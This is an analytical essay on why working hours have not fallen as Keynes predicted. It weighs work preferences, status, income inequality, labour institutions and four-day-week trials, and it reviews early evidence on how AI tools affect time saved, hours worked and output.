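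More pleasant work can lengthen hours more easily than higher pay can. Suppose a worker earning £20 an hour moves to a job that pays the same but that she enjoys more, and she values the difference at £5 an hour. An hour of work is now worth as much to her as an hour at £25 in her old job, so she has a reason to work longer (the substitution effect). But her pay has not risen, so she can't afford more time off than before, and there is almost no income effect to offset the substitution effect.

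If better jobs kept hours long, hours should have fallen more slowly as jobs improved. Friedman objects that Americans were leaving farms and dangerous factory floors long before the 1970s, while the working week was still shrinking fast. His objection seriously weakens the claim that people kept working long hours because their jobs involved less drudgery, but it weakens the claim about interesting work less, because professionals and managers still made up only 11 per cent of American workers in 1940, compared with more than a third now.

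The appeal of more interesting work is a harder explanation to apply to other countries. Germans moved into offices too, yet their working year kept getting shorter. The explanation fits better within the United States, where the best-educated people, who tend to have the most interesting jobs, had the least leisure by 2003. The Roots of Progress also mentions an American radio programme that set out in 2015 to check Keynes's prediction. The people it found who said they worked 50 to 100 hours a week were a psychotherapist and a university professor.

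Gordon's label describes occupations, not how the people in them felt. Some farmers like farming, and Friedman concedes that many clerical and sales jobs are not enjoyable. But he thinks their hardships are mild compared with ploughing or the risk of losing an arm, and that seems right.

In *Why Hasn't Economic Progress Lowered Work Hours More?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2017) explains why it matters whether people enjoy their work. If they work long hours in a futile race for status, many of the gains from economic growth are illusory. If they work because they like it more than economists assume, the gains are real and may be larger than income figures indicate. Working hours alone therefore don't show whether growth has made people better off.

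Cowen doubts that inequality drives the race, since people may compare themselves with a brother-in-law more than with Bill Gates. He also points out that the figures for working hours include time spent not working. In one study, workers reported spending about 7 per cent of the working day this way, or nearly three hours of a forty-hour week. Cowen suspects that the true share is higher, and nobody knows whether it has grown. If it has, work has become easier in a way that the figures don't show.

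### Identity, company and life without a job

Jobs also give people company and a sense of who they are. Friedman suggests that many Americans now find their friends at work rather than at church, but he considers the evidence uneven. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson cites surveys in which Americans spent 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020. Even if loneliness at home pushes people towards work, that decline came decades too late to explain why the American working week stopped shrinking.

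Stevenson's history of work as identity fits the dates better. She argues that for most of history, people had jobs to live. Work as a source of identity spread particularly among Americans who came of age in the 1960s and 1970s, and it still matters most to highly educated workers. She cites research in which people on low incomes felt more purpose in life after they retired. So identity may help explain why lawyers and professors work long hours, but probably not why cleaners do.

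Unemployed people report much lower life satisfaction than people with jobs, and lost income explains only part of the difference. Retired people do not have jobs either, yet on average they report little or no loss of satisfaction. If work itself gave life its meaning, they should suffer too. Something other than free time must therefore be hurting the unemployed.

In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) followed Germans from working age into retirement between 1984 and 2009, using a yearly survey in which people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Among the roughly 2,100 who retired from a job, average satisfaction barely changed, from 7.17 the year before retirement to 7.16 the year after. Among the 696 who had been unemployed for a long time when they retired, it rose from 6.12 to 6.47, although they had no more free time than before and only about 6 per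 cent more income.

Hetschko and colleagues think the change of label made the difference. People expect working-age adults to have jobs. An unemployed man falls short of that expectation, but it no longer applies once he can call himself retired. With health, income and other circumstances held constant, unemployed men gained 0.41 points more from retiring than men who retired from jobs. The difference was close to zero for women with no earlier unemployment, which fits the theory if people expect paid work more of men than of women.

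Other explanations are possible. A pension is more secure than unemployment benefit, and people who had been looking for work could stop, which also seems to have raised their satisfaction. But many of the unemployed had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension, so the results aren't simply due to people choosing a good time to retire. In a later analysis, Hetschko and colleagues found an even larger gain among people who retired because of outside circumstances.

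New retirees who had been unemployed were still about 0.7 points less satisfied than those who had retired from jobs. They were also poorer, less healthy and less educated, and most of the gap in satisfaction probably existed before they lost their jobs. The researchers report in VoxEU that retirement returns unemployed people to roughly the satisfaction they had before their last spell of unemployment. They conclude that loss of identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment.

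A related study that Knabe also worked on separated how people judge their lives from how they feel during the day. Long-term unemployed people rated their lives much lower than employed people did, but their mood over a whole day was about as good. They felt sadder than employed people while doing similar things, but they spent more of the day on leisure, which people enjoyed more than working. This is evidence against the idea that most people stay at work for pleasure, even after a century of improving jobs.

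These figures show little sign of Keynes's general nervous breakdown. The Germans who left jobs gave up the activity that had organised their adult lives, yet their average satisfaction stayed fairly level for the next five years. Individual reactions varied widely, with 31 per cent becoming more satisfied on retiring and 31 per cent less. These people had also accepted retirement and had no plans to return to work, so a 35-year-old who lost a career to a machine might take it much worse.

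### Busyness as a mark of status

The last claim is that people came to admire those who are always busy. In Veblen's day a gentleman showed his rank by not needing to earn money. He might spend his days on sport, politics, the army, scholarship or the arts, all of which Veblen counted as leisure (*The Busy Class*, The Wilson Quarterly). The sociologist Jonathan Gershuny argued in *Busyness as the badge of honour for the new superordinate working class* (2005) that work has since replaced leisure as the sign of high status.

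He attributes this to a change in the source of high incomes. A landowner collected rent whether or not he worked. A surgeon or a banker owes her position to human capital, meaning skills and knowledge, which brings in money only while she uses it. Other people therefore see a full diary as a sign that her skills are in demand.

Gershuny set out to explain why people feel busier even though time diaries show that they do no more total work than they used to. His theory therefore requires only a small change in hours, and his later figures show one. In a passage that Mother Jones quotes, he finds that the total work of the best-educated people has risen slightly since the 1970s, within a range of 530 to 550 minutes a day. A rise across that full range would add about two hours and twenty minutes a week. The magazine calls the evidence "only modestly convincing" and notes that highly educated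 men in one group of countries worked less in 2005 than at their peak.

Silvia Bellezza, Neeru Paharia and Anat Keinan tested the idea in experiments published in 2017. In one, some participants read about a 35-year-old man who works long hours and whose calendar is always full. Others read that he doesn't work and lives a life of leisure. Americans gave the busy man higher status, while Italians gave it to the man of leisure. According to Columbia Business School, the more people think that hard work brings social recognition, the more they admire those who skip leisure to work all the time.

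This is good evidence that Americans admire busy people, but it doesn't show that admiration lengthens the working week. Participants rated a stranger from a short description and didn't have to work longer themselves. The experiments also can't show whether Americans admired busyness less in 1950. If admiration had a large effect on hours, Italians should work far less than Americans. Their working year is only about 5 per cent shorter, and Germans work much less than both.

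Status probably affects how people talk about their work more than how many hours they work, except in professions where colleagues can see who leaves early. Where it does lengthen hours, it works like competition for status through income, because one person's busy schedule makes others seem less busy.

### Work without a wage

A person who works because she enjoys it doesn't need anyone to pay her. If a machine can make better chairs than she can, she can still spend her mornings making them. Such work could survive full automation, but statisticians would no longer record it as paid work. Unless it was housework, they would count it as leisure, as Veblen did with the scholarship and politics of gentlemen. Average hours of paid work could therefore fall almost to zero while most people stayed busy.

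Some people would probably prefer a real job with colleagues and customers, and might accept very low pay to get one. But if training and supervision alone cost more than running a machine, a firm will turn down even someone who offers to work for free.

Unpaid work can give people a sense of purpose. Stevenson notes that across 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning, largely because they were more religious. In a Japanese survey, *ikigai*, the sense that life is worth living, was only weakly linked to income and much more strongly linked to volunteering and taking part in the community. People who already have a sense of purpose may volunteer more, so the survey doesn't prove that volunteering would replace what a job provides, but it weakens the argument that purpose requires a wage.

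Stevenson also offers housework as a less comforting precedent. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed much of the need for it, but at first people responded by expecting cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. In 1965 American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week, and many felt it had lost its point. Betty Friedan had called this feeling "the problem that has no name" in 1963. For many women, a paid job was part of the solution, but full automation would rule that out.

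In the rising-wage case, how much people enjoy their jobs will probably affect hours more than any other preference. If AI takes over dull tasks and leaves people the interesting ones, they will have more reason to keep working, and hours may fall more slowly than the rise in pay implies. If it takes the interesting tasks and leaves people the lifting and cleaning, hours may fall faster. Being busy would keep its status, because it would still suggest that a person has skills employers want. Habit would slow the decline in hours a little.

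In the shared-income case, preferences are a weak reason to expect long hours of paid work. Unearned income would let people work less without cutting their spending, so habit would do little to keep them working. A busy schedule would also no longer signal much status once a machine could do the same work for less. In *How Busyness Became the New Status Symbol*, Bellezza (2024) already asks whether a "leisure renaissance" is near.

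People's contentment in that case would depend partly on what they expect of one another. Hetschko and colleagues cite research showing that in Britain the gap in satisfaction between people with and without jobs is smaller where local unemployment is higher. Other researchers found the same in Germany, Australia and South Africa. If hardly anyone had a job, having none would carry little shame, and most people might come to feel more like today's retired than today's unemployed. That is a guess, because these studies compare places where most adults still worked, and the change would be much larger. The worst period would probably come early, when some people had lost their jobs and most of their neighbours still had theirs.

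If the income from the machines isn't shared, preferences will matter least. People who need money for food will look for work whether or not they want to work, and losing income will feel worse at first because they are used to having it. Those who find no job will have little income, and will also feel ashamed for as long as others expect them to work. The machines' owners, however, would get their rank from what they owned, as Veblen's gentlemen did, and might go back to showing it by doing no paid work.

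## How the gains were shared and who set the hours

Most American families' incomes grew very slowly for decades after 1973, and in much of the world employers, unions and governments have more say over the length of the working week than any one worker. Both facts cast doubt on explanations based on wants and tastes, which treat long hours as a choice. Those explanations assume that most people received the gains from growth as higher pay, and that anyone who preferred a shorter week could get one.

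### Slow growth in the middle

Friedman argues that Keynes was wrong about living standards as well as hours, because average income is a poor guide to the typical family's income. If five families earn £20,000, £30,000, £40,000, £50,000 and £60,000, and the richest family's income doubles, the average rises from £40,000 to £52,000, but the median (the middle family's income) stays at £40,000.

American median family income, after inflation, grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3 per cent a year from then until 2012. The working week stopped shrinking at about the time income growth slowed. At the average growth rate for 1947 to 2012, median family income would rise a little over 3.5-fold in a century, or 4.6-fold after adjusting for smaller families, while output per person was on course to rise eightfold.

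Growth in hourly pay slowed even more sharply. Nonsupervisory workers at private nonfarm firms earned $12.27 an hour in 1947, $21.23 in 1973 and $20.13 in 2013, all in 2013 prices. People whose pay isn't rising have no gains to take as free time, so Friedman can explain why the workweek stopped shrinking without assuming that Americans came to like work or shopping more.

Friedman also points out that some output never reaches families. Replacing worn-out machines and buildings took just under 10 per cent of American output in 1929 and just under 16 per cent in 2013, and the share spent on defence rose by about four percentage points. Together these changes would reduce an eightfold rise in output to roughly a sevenfold rise in what is left for everything else, so they matter much less than inequality.

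Boppart and Krusell's rule, under which hours fall slowly as pay rises, suggests roughly how much of Keynes's error inequality can explain. An eightfold rise in pay would cut the 47-hour week of 1930 to 31 hours, a 4.6-fold rise to about 35, and a 3.5-fold rise to about 37. Unequal growth therefore accounts for perhaps four to six hours of the gap between Keynes's forecast and the actual week of 39 hours. Friedman explains well why the week stopped shrinking, but even with equal growth it would probably have been twice as long as Keynes expected.

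### Whether incomes really stagnated

Some economists think that figures like Friedman's exaggerate the slowdown because they leave out taxes and many government benefits. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites Congressional Budget Office estimates that median household income after taxes and benefits grew 55 per cent between 1990 and 2019. That is 1.5 per cent a year, which would raise income 4.5-fold in a century.

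This is a serious objection to the claim that families in the middle gained almost nothing, but it doesn't make the long working week easier to explain. Most benefits don't rise when people work longer, so, like a small lottery prize, they have an income effect and little or no substitution effect. If benefits grew while hourly pay didn't rise, people should have worked less. Part of the reason they didn't may be that many benefits, such as Social Security pensions, go to people who have already retired.

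The gains were unequal on this broader measure too. Fortune (2026) reports that the top 1 per cent's share of income after taxes and benefits doubled from 7 to 14 per cent between 1979 and 2022, while the share of the middle three fifths of households fell by six percentage points. According to the Peterson Foundation, average income before taxes and benefits rose by 144 per cent in the top fifth of households between 1982 and 2022 and by 48 per cent in the middle fifth.

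Official price indices may overstate inflation, partly because they miss improvements in what people can buy, but a constant overstatement would not explain the slowdown in median income growth. Correcting for an overstatement of half a point a year would raise growth after 1973 from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent a year, but it would also raise the earlier rate from 2.8 to 3.3 per cent. Friedman makes this point about the growing variety of goods, which could cancel the slowdown only if variety had begun to grow faster just as income growth slowed.

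Newer data allow a better test. Census figures in *Real Median Family Income in the United States*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, run to 2025 and show much faster growth since 2012.

| Period | Growth in median family income, per year | Rise in a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 (Friedman) | 2.8% | 16-fold |
| 1973–2012 (Friedman) | 0.3% | 1.3-fold |
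| 2012–2025 (FRED) | 2.1% | 8-fold |

If Friedman is right, American hours should have started falling again as incomes recovered, and OECD figures give this some support, though a comparison of two periods is thin evidence. Median family income rose by about a fifth between 1985 and 2000 and again between 2000 and 2024. Annual hours per worker hardly changed in the first period but fell by 4.5 per cent in the second. The likely reason is that until 1999 a growing share of women had jobs, which raised family incomes even where nobody's hourly pay went up. Once that share stopped growing, more of the rise in income had to come from pay. Boppart and Krusell's rule predicts that hours fall by just under 4 per cent when pay rises by a fifth, which is close to the fall after 2000.

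The account explains the best-educated Americans less well. They had the largest gains they could have taken as free time, but they had the least leisure by 2003. It also explains other countries poorly. Friedman notes that inequality widened in nearly all rich countries, yet average hours in Germany and France kept falling long after the American week had stopped shrinking.

### Working hours in 160 countries

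A country's income predicts its working hours poorly, which suggests that growing wealth does not shorten the working week by itself. *How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) combines labour surveys from 160 countries, which hold 97 per cent of the world's people. Adults aged 15 and over average about 25 hours of work a week, counting those without jobs as zero and leaving out housework. Some of the lowest averages are in France, South Africa and Afghanistan, and some of the highest are in Madagascar, Vietnam and China. Gethin and Saez call the idea that people in richer countries work clearly less "entirely wrong" for people of prime working age.

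According to the NBER summary, adults work an average of 23 hours a week in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 20 in high-income ones. The young and the old account for much of the drop. Among people aged 20 to 59, hours are about the same at most levels of development, because women's paid work rises as men's falls. Ramey and Francis found the same pattern in the United States over the twentieth century.

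Teenagers and older people do work less in richer countries, but Gethin and Saez attribute this to governments' choices about schooling and public pensions rather than to higher incomes. Once they account for school attendance and pension coverage, national income no longer predicts how much these groups work.

That conclusion goes too far. A country has to be fairly rich before it can keep nearly all its sixteen-year-olds in school and pay pensions to most people over 65, so comparing only countries with the same schooling and pensions removes one of the main ways wealth shortens working lives. The comparison of countries today also has to fit with the long-run record in *Global Labour Hours in Paid & Unpaid Work*, which shows working hours falling worldwide since 1800 as productivity rose. It seems more accurate to say that growth makes shorter hours possible, and that laws and institutions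 affect how much time off people get, at what age, and whether men or women get it.

### Taxes, unions and holidays

In 2004, the economist Edward Prescott offered a simpler explanation for the gap in working hours between Europe and America. Taxes reduce what a worker keeps from an extra hour, and European taxes are higher. *Work and Leisure in the U.S. and Europe* (Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote, 2005) tested this explanation against older studies of how people respond to changes in take-home pay.

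On Prescott's figures, an American kept roughly 60 cents of each extra dollar earned, and a German or French worker kept roughly 40, a third less. At the time, people of working age in Germany and France averaged 18.3 hours of paid work a week, 27 per cent less than the American average of 25.1. For taxes to explain the whole gap, a 1 per cent fall in take-home pay would have to cut hours by about 0.75 per cent. Alesina and colleagues consider 0.18 per cent sensible for men, which means taxes would reduce men's hours by only about 7 per cent. Women respond much more strongly, so taxes could explain the whole gap among married women. Alesina and colleagues conclude that taxes explain at most half of the overall gap.

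The timing also counts against taxes as the explanation for the fall in European hours. Hours fell steadily from the mid-1970s, but most of the tax rises came before the late 1980s. When Alesina and colleagues followed several countries over time, the effect of taxes disappeared once they accounted for union membership or labour regulation. Twenty years later, Gethin and Saez found much the same with far more countries in their working paper *Global Working Hours* (2025). Higher taxes go with shorter hours, and the link weakens only partly after accounting for government benefits. It disappears after accounting for working-time rules and the share of workers in formal jobs (those with contracts and legal protections).

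The estimated effects of these institutions are large. The NBER summary puts working hours about 20 per cent lower in countries with the strictest workplace rules than in countries with none, and 2 to 3 per cent lower for each extra 1 per cent of national income that governments spend on social programmes. These are comparisons between countries, so they can't show how much the rules themselves reduce hours. Some of the difference may arise because voters who want more free time elect governments that pass such rules.

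Lasting cultural differences don't explain the gap between American and European working hours well. Before the First World War, American workers had shorter hours than French and German ones, and in the late 1960s hours were about equal. According to Alesina and colleagues, the change came in the 1970s, when European industries got into trouble while unions were strong.

Suppose a steelworks has 1,000 workers on forty hours a week, and falling orders mean it needs only 36,000 hours of work a week. The owners would prefer to sack 100 people. A union that wants to keep all its members will demand a 36-hour week for everybody, and European unions made such demands under the slogan "work less, work all". They usually asked for higher hourly pay as well, to keep weekly incomes from falling. That makes each hour of work 11 per cent more expensive, and the steelworks may then cut back further.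 These policies shortened hours, but Alesina and colleagues find that they don't seem to have raised employment.

Europeans took much of their gain as holidays. Working fewer weeks a year accounted for 44 per cent of the gap in working hours between the United States and Germany, and 39 per cent of the gap with France. Shorter ordinary weeks accounted for about a quarter of the gap for both countries. American law guaranteed no paid leave, while German law guaranteed 20 days and German unions and employers had agreed on almost 30.

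Collective agreements can matter more than the law. The legal week is 35 hours in France and 48 in Germany, according to WageIndicator's *Is the 40-hour work week dead?*, yet the average German worker worked 160 fewer hours than the average French worker in 2024. Bargaining also helps explain why annual working hours in Britain fell by 18 per cent between 1911 and 1921, even though people were no richer. In 1919 and 1920, unions and employers in many industries agreed on a week of about 48 hours.

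Friedman doubts that institutions explain the American record, because they were flexible enough to let the week fall from nearly 70 hours to under 40. He sees no reason for them to have become rigid in the 1970s. But the institutions that shortened the week may have become weaker. Friedman lists falling union membership among the suggested causes of inequality. If unions had won both higher pay and shorter weeks, their decline would have slowed progress on both.

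### The hours people say they want

Surveys that ask people how long they would like to work can help to show whether they chose their hours or had them imposed. *Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) uses a German survey that asked people how many hours they would choose if their income changed along with their hours. The condition about income was there to stop people from answering as if they could work less for the same pay.

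In 2019 the full-time workers in the survey usually worked 42.7 hours a week and wanted to work 37.5. More than two thirds wanted shorter hours, nearly a quarter were content, and fewer than one in ten wanted longer hours. People with take-home pay of around €5,000 a month wanted to work over eight fewer hours a week. This suggests that some high earners would like to take part of their higher pay as free time but can't.

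Workers' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In another large German survey, about 90 per cent of workers say they want neither longer nor shorter hours. That survey asks whether people would like to work fewer hours for correspondingly less pay, without first asking them to imagine that they could choose freely. Jarosch and colleagues suspect that people take it as a question about what they are actually trying to do.

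They then estimated how much different legal limits on the working week would be worth to workers. A lower limit helps people who want to work less and harms people who want to work more. Workers would benefit most from a limit of 37 hours, though even a limit of 32 would be slightly better for them than the present 48. The estimated gain from a 37-hour limit, which is largest for high earners, is 0.8 to 1.6 per cent of national income in the March 2025 version of the paper and 0.6 to 1.2 per cent in a revised abstract by Jarosch and colleagues.

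These figures leave out losses to other people. When workers go home earlier, machines stand idle, owners earn less and the government collects less tax. If shorter hours didn't raise output per hour, any limit below 43 hours would make the country slightly worse off overall. If they raised it by as much as the German pay data suggest, the best limit would be 36 hours and the gain almost 4 per cent of national income. This more optimistic estimate relies on the fact that Germans who work about 35 hours earn more per hour than similar people who work longer. But Jarosch and colleagues calculate hourly pay by dividing monthly income by hours worked, so unpaid overtime automatically makes long hours look unproductive. The 37-hour figure is best read as the limit that suits German workers, which may not be the best one for the whole economy.

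Americans give very different answers. In the same researchers' April 2024 survey, over 40 per cent of full-time workers wanted longer hours at the same hourly pay and only slightly more than 20 per cent wanted shorter ones. Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2023), in *Work Hours Mismatch*, inferred American workers' preferences from which employers they moved to, and also found that people tend to work less than they would like. The average worker would need a 12 per cent pay rise to be as well off as at an employer offering ideal hours.

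Even if every German in the survey got the hours they asked for, the average full-time week would still be 37.5 hours. In the United States, it would get longer. Rigid schedules therefore explain very little of the gap between today's week and a fifteen-hour one, at least given people's current preferences. But people answered the survey while most others were working full time, and their answers might change if that changed.

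### Why it is hard to act alone

An afternoon off is more useful when other people have it off too. A worker may not want to give up a fifth of her pay for free Fridays if everybody she knows is busy then, but she might if they were all free. When some people work less, others may therefore want to as well. Alesina and colleagues call this a social multiplier and think it could at most double the response of working hours to a change such as a tax rise. They also found that people are slightly happier where the law requires longer holidays, though they warn that this falls well short of a case for any particular policy.

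Employers have reasons to refuse shorter hours. Suppose each employee costs £100 a week in training, equipment and supervision, however long she works, plus £20 an hour in pay. She then costs £22.50 an hour if she works forty hours a week and £25 if she works twenty, so two half-time workers cost 11 per cent more than one full-time worker. A firm may also need its staff to work at the same time, and may suspect that someone who asks for a shorter week isn't committed to the job.

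A firm that shortens its week can lose customers to its rivals. *The Tragedy of Productivity* models firms that compete for a fixed amount of spending and must decide what to do when their workers become more productive. For example, suppose two bakeries share £1,000 a week in sales in proportion to the bread they bake, and new ovens double what each can bake in an hour. If both halve their hours, each still takes £500. If only one does, the other bakes two thirds of the bread and takes £667. Both therefore keep their old hours, and each ends up with £500 and no extra time off.

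The bakery example shows why a rule for all firms can shorten hours when no single firm will. But when both bakeries keep their old hours, customers, including the bakers themselves, get twice as much bread for the same money. The model leaves out this benefit and so treats the long hours as pure waste. A better conclusion is that competition pushes firms to pass on productivity gains as cheaper goods rather than shorter hours, even where workers would prefer some of each.

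### Four-day-week trials

Many governments and companies have tried a four-day week. New Labor Forum, a labour-studies journal, lists national pilots in Portugal, Scotland and Belgium, a 36-hour scheme for companies in the Dominican Republic, and four-day weeks for government staff in the United Arab Emirates and Tokyo. These trials can show whether a particular organisation can rearrange its work without serious harm and whether its staff like the result.

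Trials of a four-day week can't show what would happen if every employer adopted one. A firm that goes from 40 hours to 32 on the same weekly pay raises its hourly pay by 25 per cent, so it breaks even only if its staff get 25 per cent more done per hour or save it money in some other way. The firms that volunteer are probably those that expect to manage this. An office that can drop half its meetings is more likely to sign up than a nursing home, where someone must be with residents all day. Some employers also don't bear the full cost themselves. Governments can use taxes to pay for their own staff's day off, and a Spanish pilot announced in 2021 covered private employers' wage costs for the fifth day, according to an article on ZNetwork. Success with that funding is weak evidence of what an unsubsidised firm could afford.

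Some of the results would also change if the four-day week became universal. A firm that offers Fridays off while its rivals don't can attract better applicants and keep its staff longer, but it would lose that advantage once every firm did the same. But workers might enjoy their Fridays more if their friends were free. Trials in single firms therefore overstate the benefit to employers and may understate the benefit to employees.

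Turning trials into law has been difficult. In 2025 the Spanish government proposed cutting the legal working week from 40 hours to 37.5 with no loss of pay. This was a much smaller change than a four-day week, but business opposition to it still split the governing coalition.

### Unemployment or a three-day week

The economist Alex Tabarrok points out that AI would cut total working hours by the same amount whether it put 40 per cent of workers out of a job or gave everyone a three-day week (Lichtenberg, 2026, *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*). Sixty people working 40 hours a week and a hundred people working 24 hours both work 2,400 hours in total, but most people would call the first outcome a catastrophe and be delighted by the second. Tabarrok also notes that American working hours have fallen by about 40 per cent since 1870 without a matching rise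 in unemployment, and suggests that governments declare an "AI dividend" in the form of extra public holidays.

Baker (2026), in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, makes a similar proposal with figures for the United States. About 150 million people each work 1,800 hours a year, a total of 270 billion hours. Baker says that if AI raised productivity by a third, the country could produce the same output in 180 billion hours, or 1,200 per worker, which would allow a thirty-hour week and twelve weeks' holiday. The calculation is slightly wrong, because a rise of a third would reduce the total only to about 202 billion hours, or 1,350 per worker, which is close to the present German figure. Reaching 1,200 hours would require productivity to rise by half.

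In either version, people take the whole gain as time off and none as goods, but in the past they have taken only about a fifth of productivity growth as time off. Work-sharing also works only if people can do one another's jobs. If AI replaces translators but not surgeons, a shorter week for surgeons creates no openings for translators. Employers would also have to pass the gain on in wages, because a worker who goes from 1,800 hours to 1,200 needs a 50 per cent rise in hourly pay to keep the same income. Lichtenberg quotes a technology executive whose staff now do eight hours' work in two, and who responded by asking for twenty hours' worth.

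Baker thinks that business interests have blocked shorter hours in America and that the remedy is political. That may be right, but workers won shorter hours in the past partly because employers needed their labor. A strike at a steelworks cost the owners money every day it lasted. If machines could do the strikers' jobs, a strike would cost the owners little, and unions would lose their main means of turning higher productivity into time off.

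Workers would still have votes, which don't depend on being useful to an employer, so a parliament could pass a 24-hour week even if unions had no power. But a limit on hours can only share out work that employers still want people to do. If a person costs £20 an hour and a machine does the same work for £18, an employer who can no longer use a worker for a fifth day has no reason to hire another person for that day. Even in the 1970s and 1980s, when employers had no such alternative for most jobs, European work-sharing doesn't seem to have raised employment.

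The economist James Meade foresaw this problem in 1965, and Friedman considers his forecast more likely than Keynes's. Meade expected automated industries to need only a small part of the population, and wages to fall as everyone else competed for work. Most people would then become an "immiserized proletariat" of butlers, footmen and kitchen maids to the owners of the machines. Friedman proposes that governments rebuild roads, bridges and other public works, which would create better jobs than domestic service, but only for as long as the construction needs people.

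If income is not shared, replacing unemployment with a shorter week for everyone would be fairer but would leave nearly everyone poor. Suppose the hourly wage falls to 36 per cent of its present level, from $20 to $7.20. If sixty people out of a hundred worked 40 hours a week, they would earn $288 each and the other forty would earn nothing. If all hundred worked 24 hours, each would earn about $173, compared with $800 for a 40-hour week before the fall. Keynes could recommend sharing out the work because he assumed that everyone would have enough to live on anyway.

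If the income from machines were shared, people would not need a law to get a short week. Someone with a large unearned income can turn down a forty-hour job, so an employer who still wants her has to offer hours that suit her. Workers would then set the hours instead of employers, and the political struggle would be over the income. American output kept rising for forty years after 1973 while most of the gains went to people near the top, so a country that wanted to share the income from machines would have to arrange it deliberately. People could probably win such an arrangement more easily while employers still needed them.

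Institutions would affect the working week most in the rising-wage case. Boppart and Krusell's rule predicts a fall to about 35½ hours in thirty years if the typical worker's pay grows by 2 per cent a year. If pay grew by only 0.3 per cent, as median family income did after 1973, the week would still be over 39 hours, however fast output rose. Americans could reach shorter hours sooner by adopting German holidays, agreements and part-time jobs. Germans work 26 per cent fewer hours a year than Americans, and under the rule a reduction of that size would take about 75 years with pay growing at 2 per cent. But a campaign for such changes would have to persuade a workforce in which twice as many people want longer hours as want shorter ones, and that is unlikely to change until their pay has been rising for some time.

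## What AI has done to working hours so far

AI already saves many workers some time, but there is little sign yet that they go home earlier. Suppose each of forty accountants can now finish a forty-hour week's work in 39 hours. They could each use the spare hour to produce more, do a more interesting part of the job, work at an easier pace or leave early. Their firm could also dismiss one of them, because the other 39 can do all the work in forty hours each. Hours per worker fall only if the accountants leave early, but hours per adult also fall if the firm dismisses one and she finds no other job.

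### How much time people save

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) uses a regular survey of Americans that asks people who used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. With non-users counted as saving nothing, the estimated savings were 1.4 per cent of all working hours in late 2024 and 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. If American workers took the 2.2 per cent as time off, they would gain an average of about 39 hours each a year, or roughly one week's holiday.

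Europeans report larger savings. The median AI user saves three hours a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). The figure comes from a European Central Bank survey of about 20,000 people a month in eleven euro countries. Just under half of all workers save time with AI, so the bank's economists estimate the saving at about 3.8 per cent of all working hours. This estimate is probably too low because it uses the median, and a small group of users reports very large savings.

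People are not good at judging how much time AI saves them. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but thought they had been faster. Better tools may since have removed the slowdown, but they may not have improved people's estimates. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 56.5 per cent of the developers surveyed said they now spent less time coding, yet logs showed that AI users were typing more each month.

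### Shorter and longer days

The best test of whether AI has shortened working hours comes from Denmark, where researchers could check workers' answers against official records. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from eleven occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. The researchers then compared the recorded pay and hours of chatbot users and non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Two years after the release, they found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent.

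An earlier version of the Danish study, *Large Language Models* (2025), put the average time saving at 3 per cent. If users had taken all of that as time off, it should have shown up in the records. But under Boppart and Krusell's rule, people take only about a fifth of a productivity gain as free time. Here that would be 0.6 per cent, which is too little for the study to detect. The rule also applies only when pay rises, and these workers' pay didn't. So the Danish result rules out a large fall in hours but is consistent with the slow decline of the past. The records may also miss changes in unrecorded hours, such as when a teacher on a fixed salary leaves early or marks essays at night.

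*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025), an American study, reports a very different result. The researchers used time diaries from about 124,000 people between 2004 and 2023, leaving out the technology sector. They had a language model compare each occupation's tasks with the text of AI patents, then ranked occupations from least to most exposed to AI. After ChatGPT's release, weekly hours rose by 3.75 hours more in an occupation three quarters of the way up the ranking than in one a quarter of the way up. People mostly gave up time spent socialising, relaxing and travelling.

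That effect is probably too large to attribute to AI. It is more than a tenth of the 35.2 hours the average person in the sample worked, and the diaries end in 2023. Even a year later, by Bick and colleagues' figures, AI was saving Americans only 1.4 per cent of their working hours. The sample also includes some unemployed people, so average hours can rise because more people have jobs.

Another problem is that exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not anyone there uses it, so anything else that happened to office jobs in 2023 could affect the result. In Denmark, for example, employment of young workers also fell in exposed occupations, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the fall.

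### More output

The clearest evidence that saved time goes into more output comes from coding agents, AI systems that write and change software over many steps. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed code changes per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

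In their main estimate, He and colleagues link AI use to a rise of about 46 per cent in each developer's output. The rest of the total increase came from company-wide changes, some of which may also be due to AI. The typical code change nearly doubled in size, so the extra output did not come from developers splitting their work into trivial changes to meet the target.

The developers seem to have worked slightly longer. They were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of their activity outside their usual hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. These figures overstate the increase in working time, because every additional code change leaves a timestamp that counts as activity. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the added output, so most of it came from doing more each day.

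Some of the time also came from checking less. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check, and the company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, but that is a crude measure of quality.

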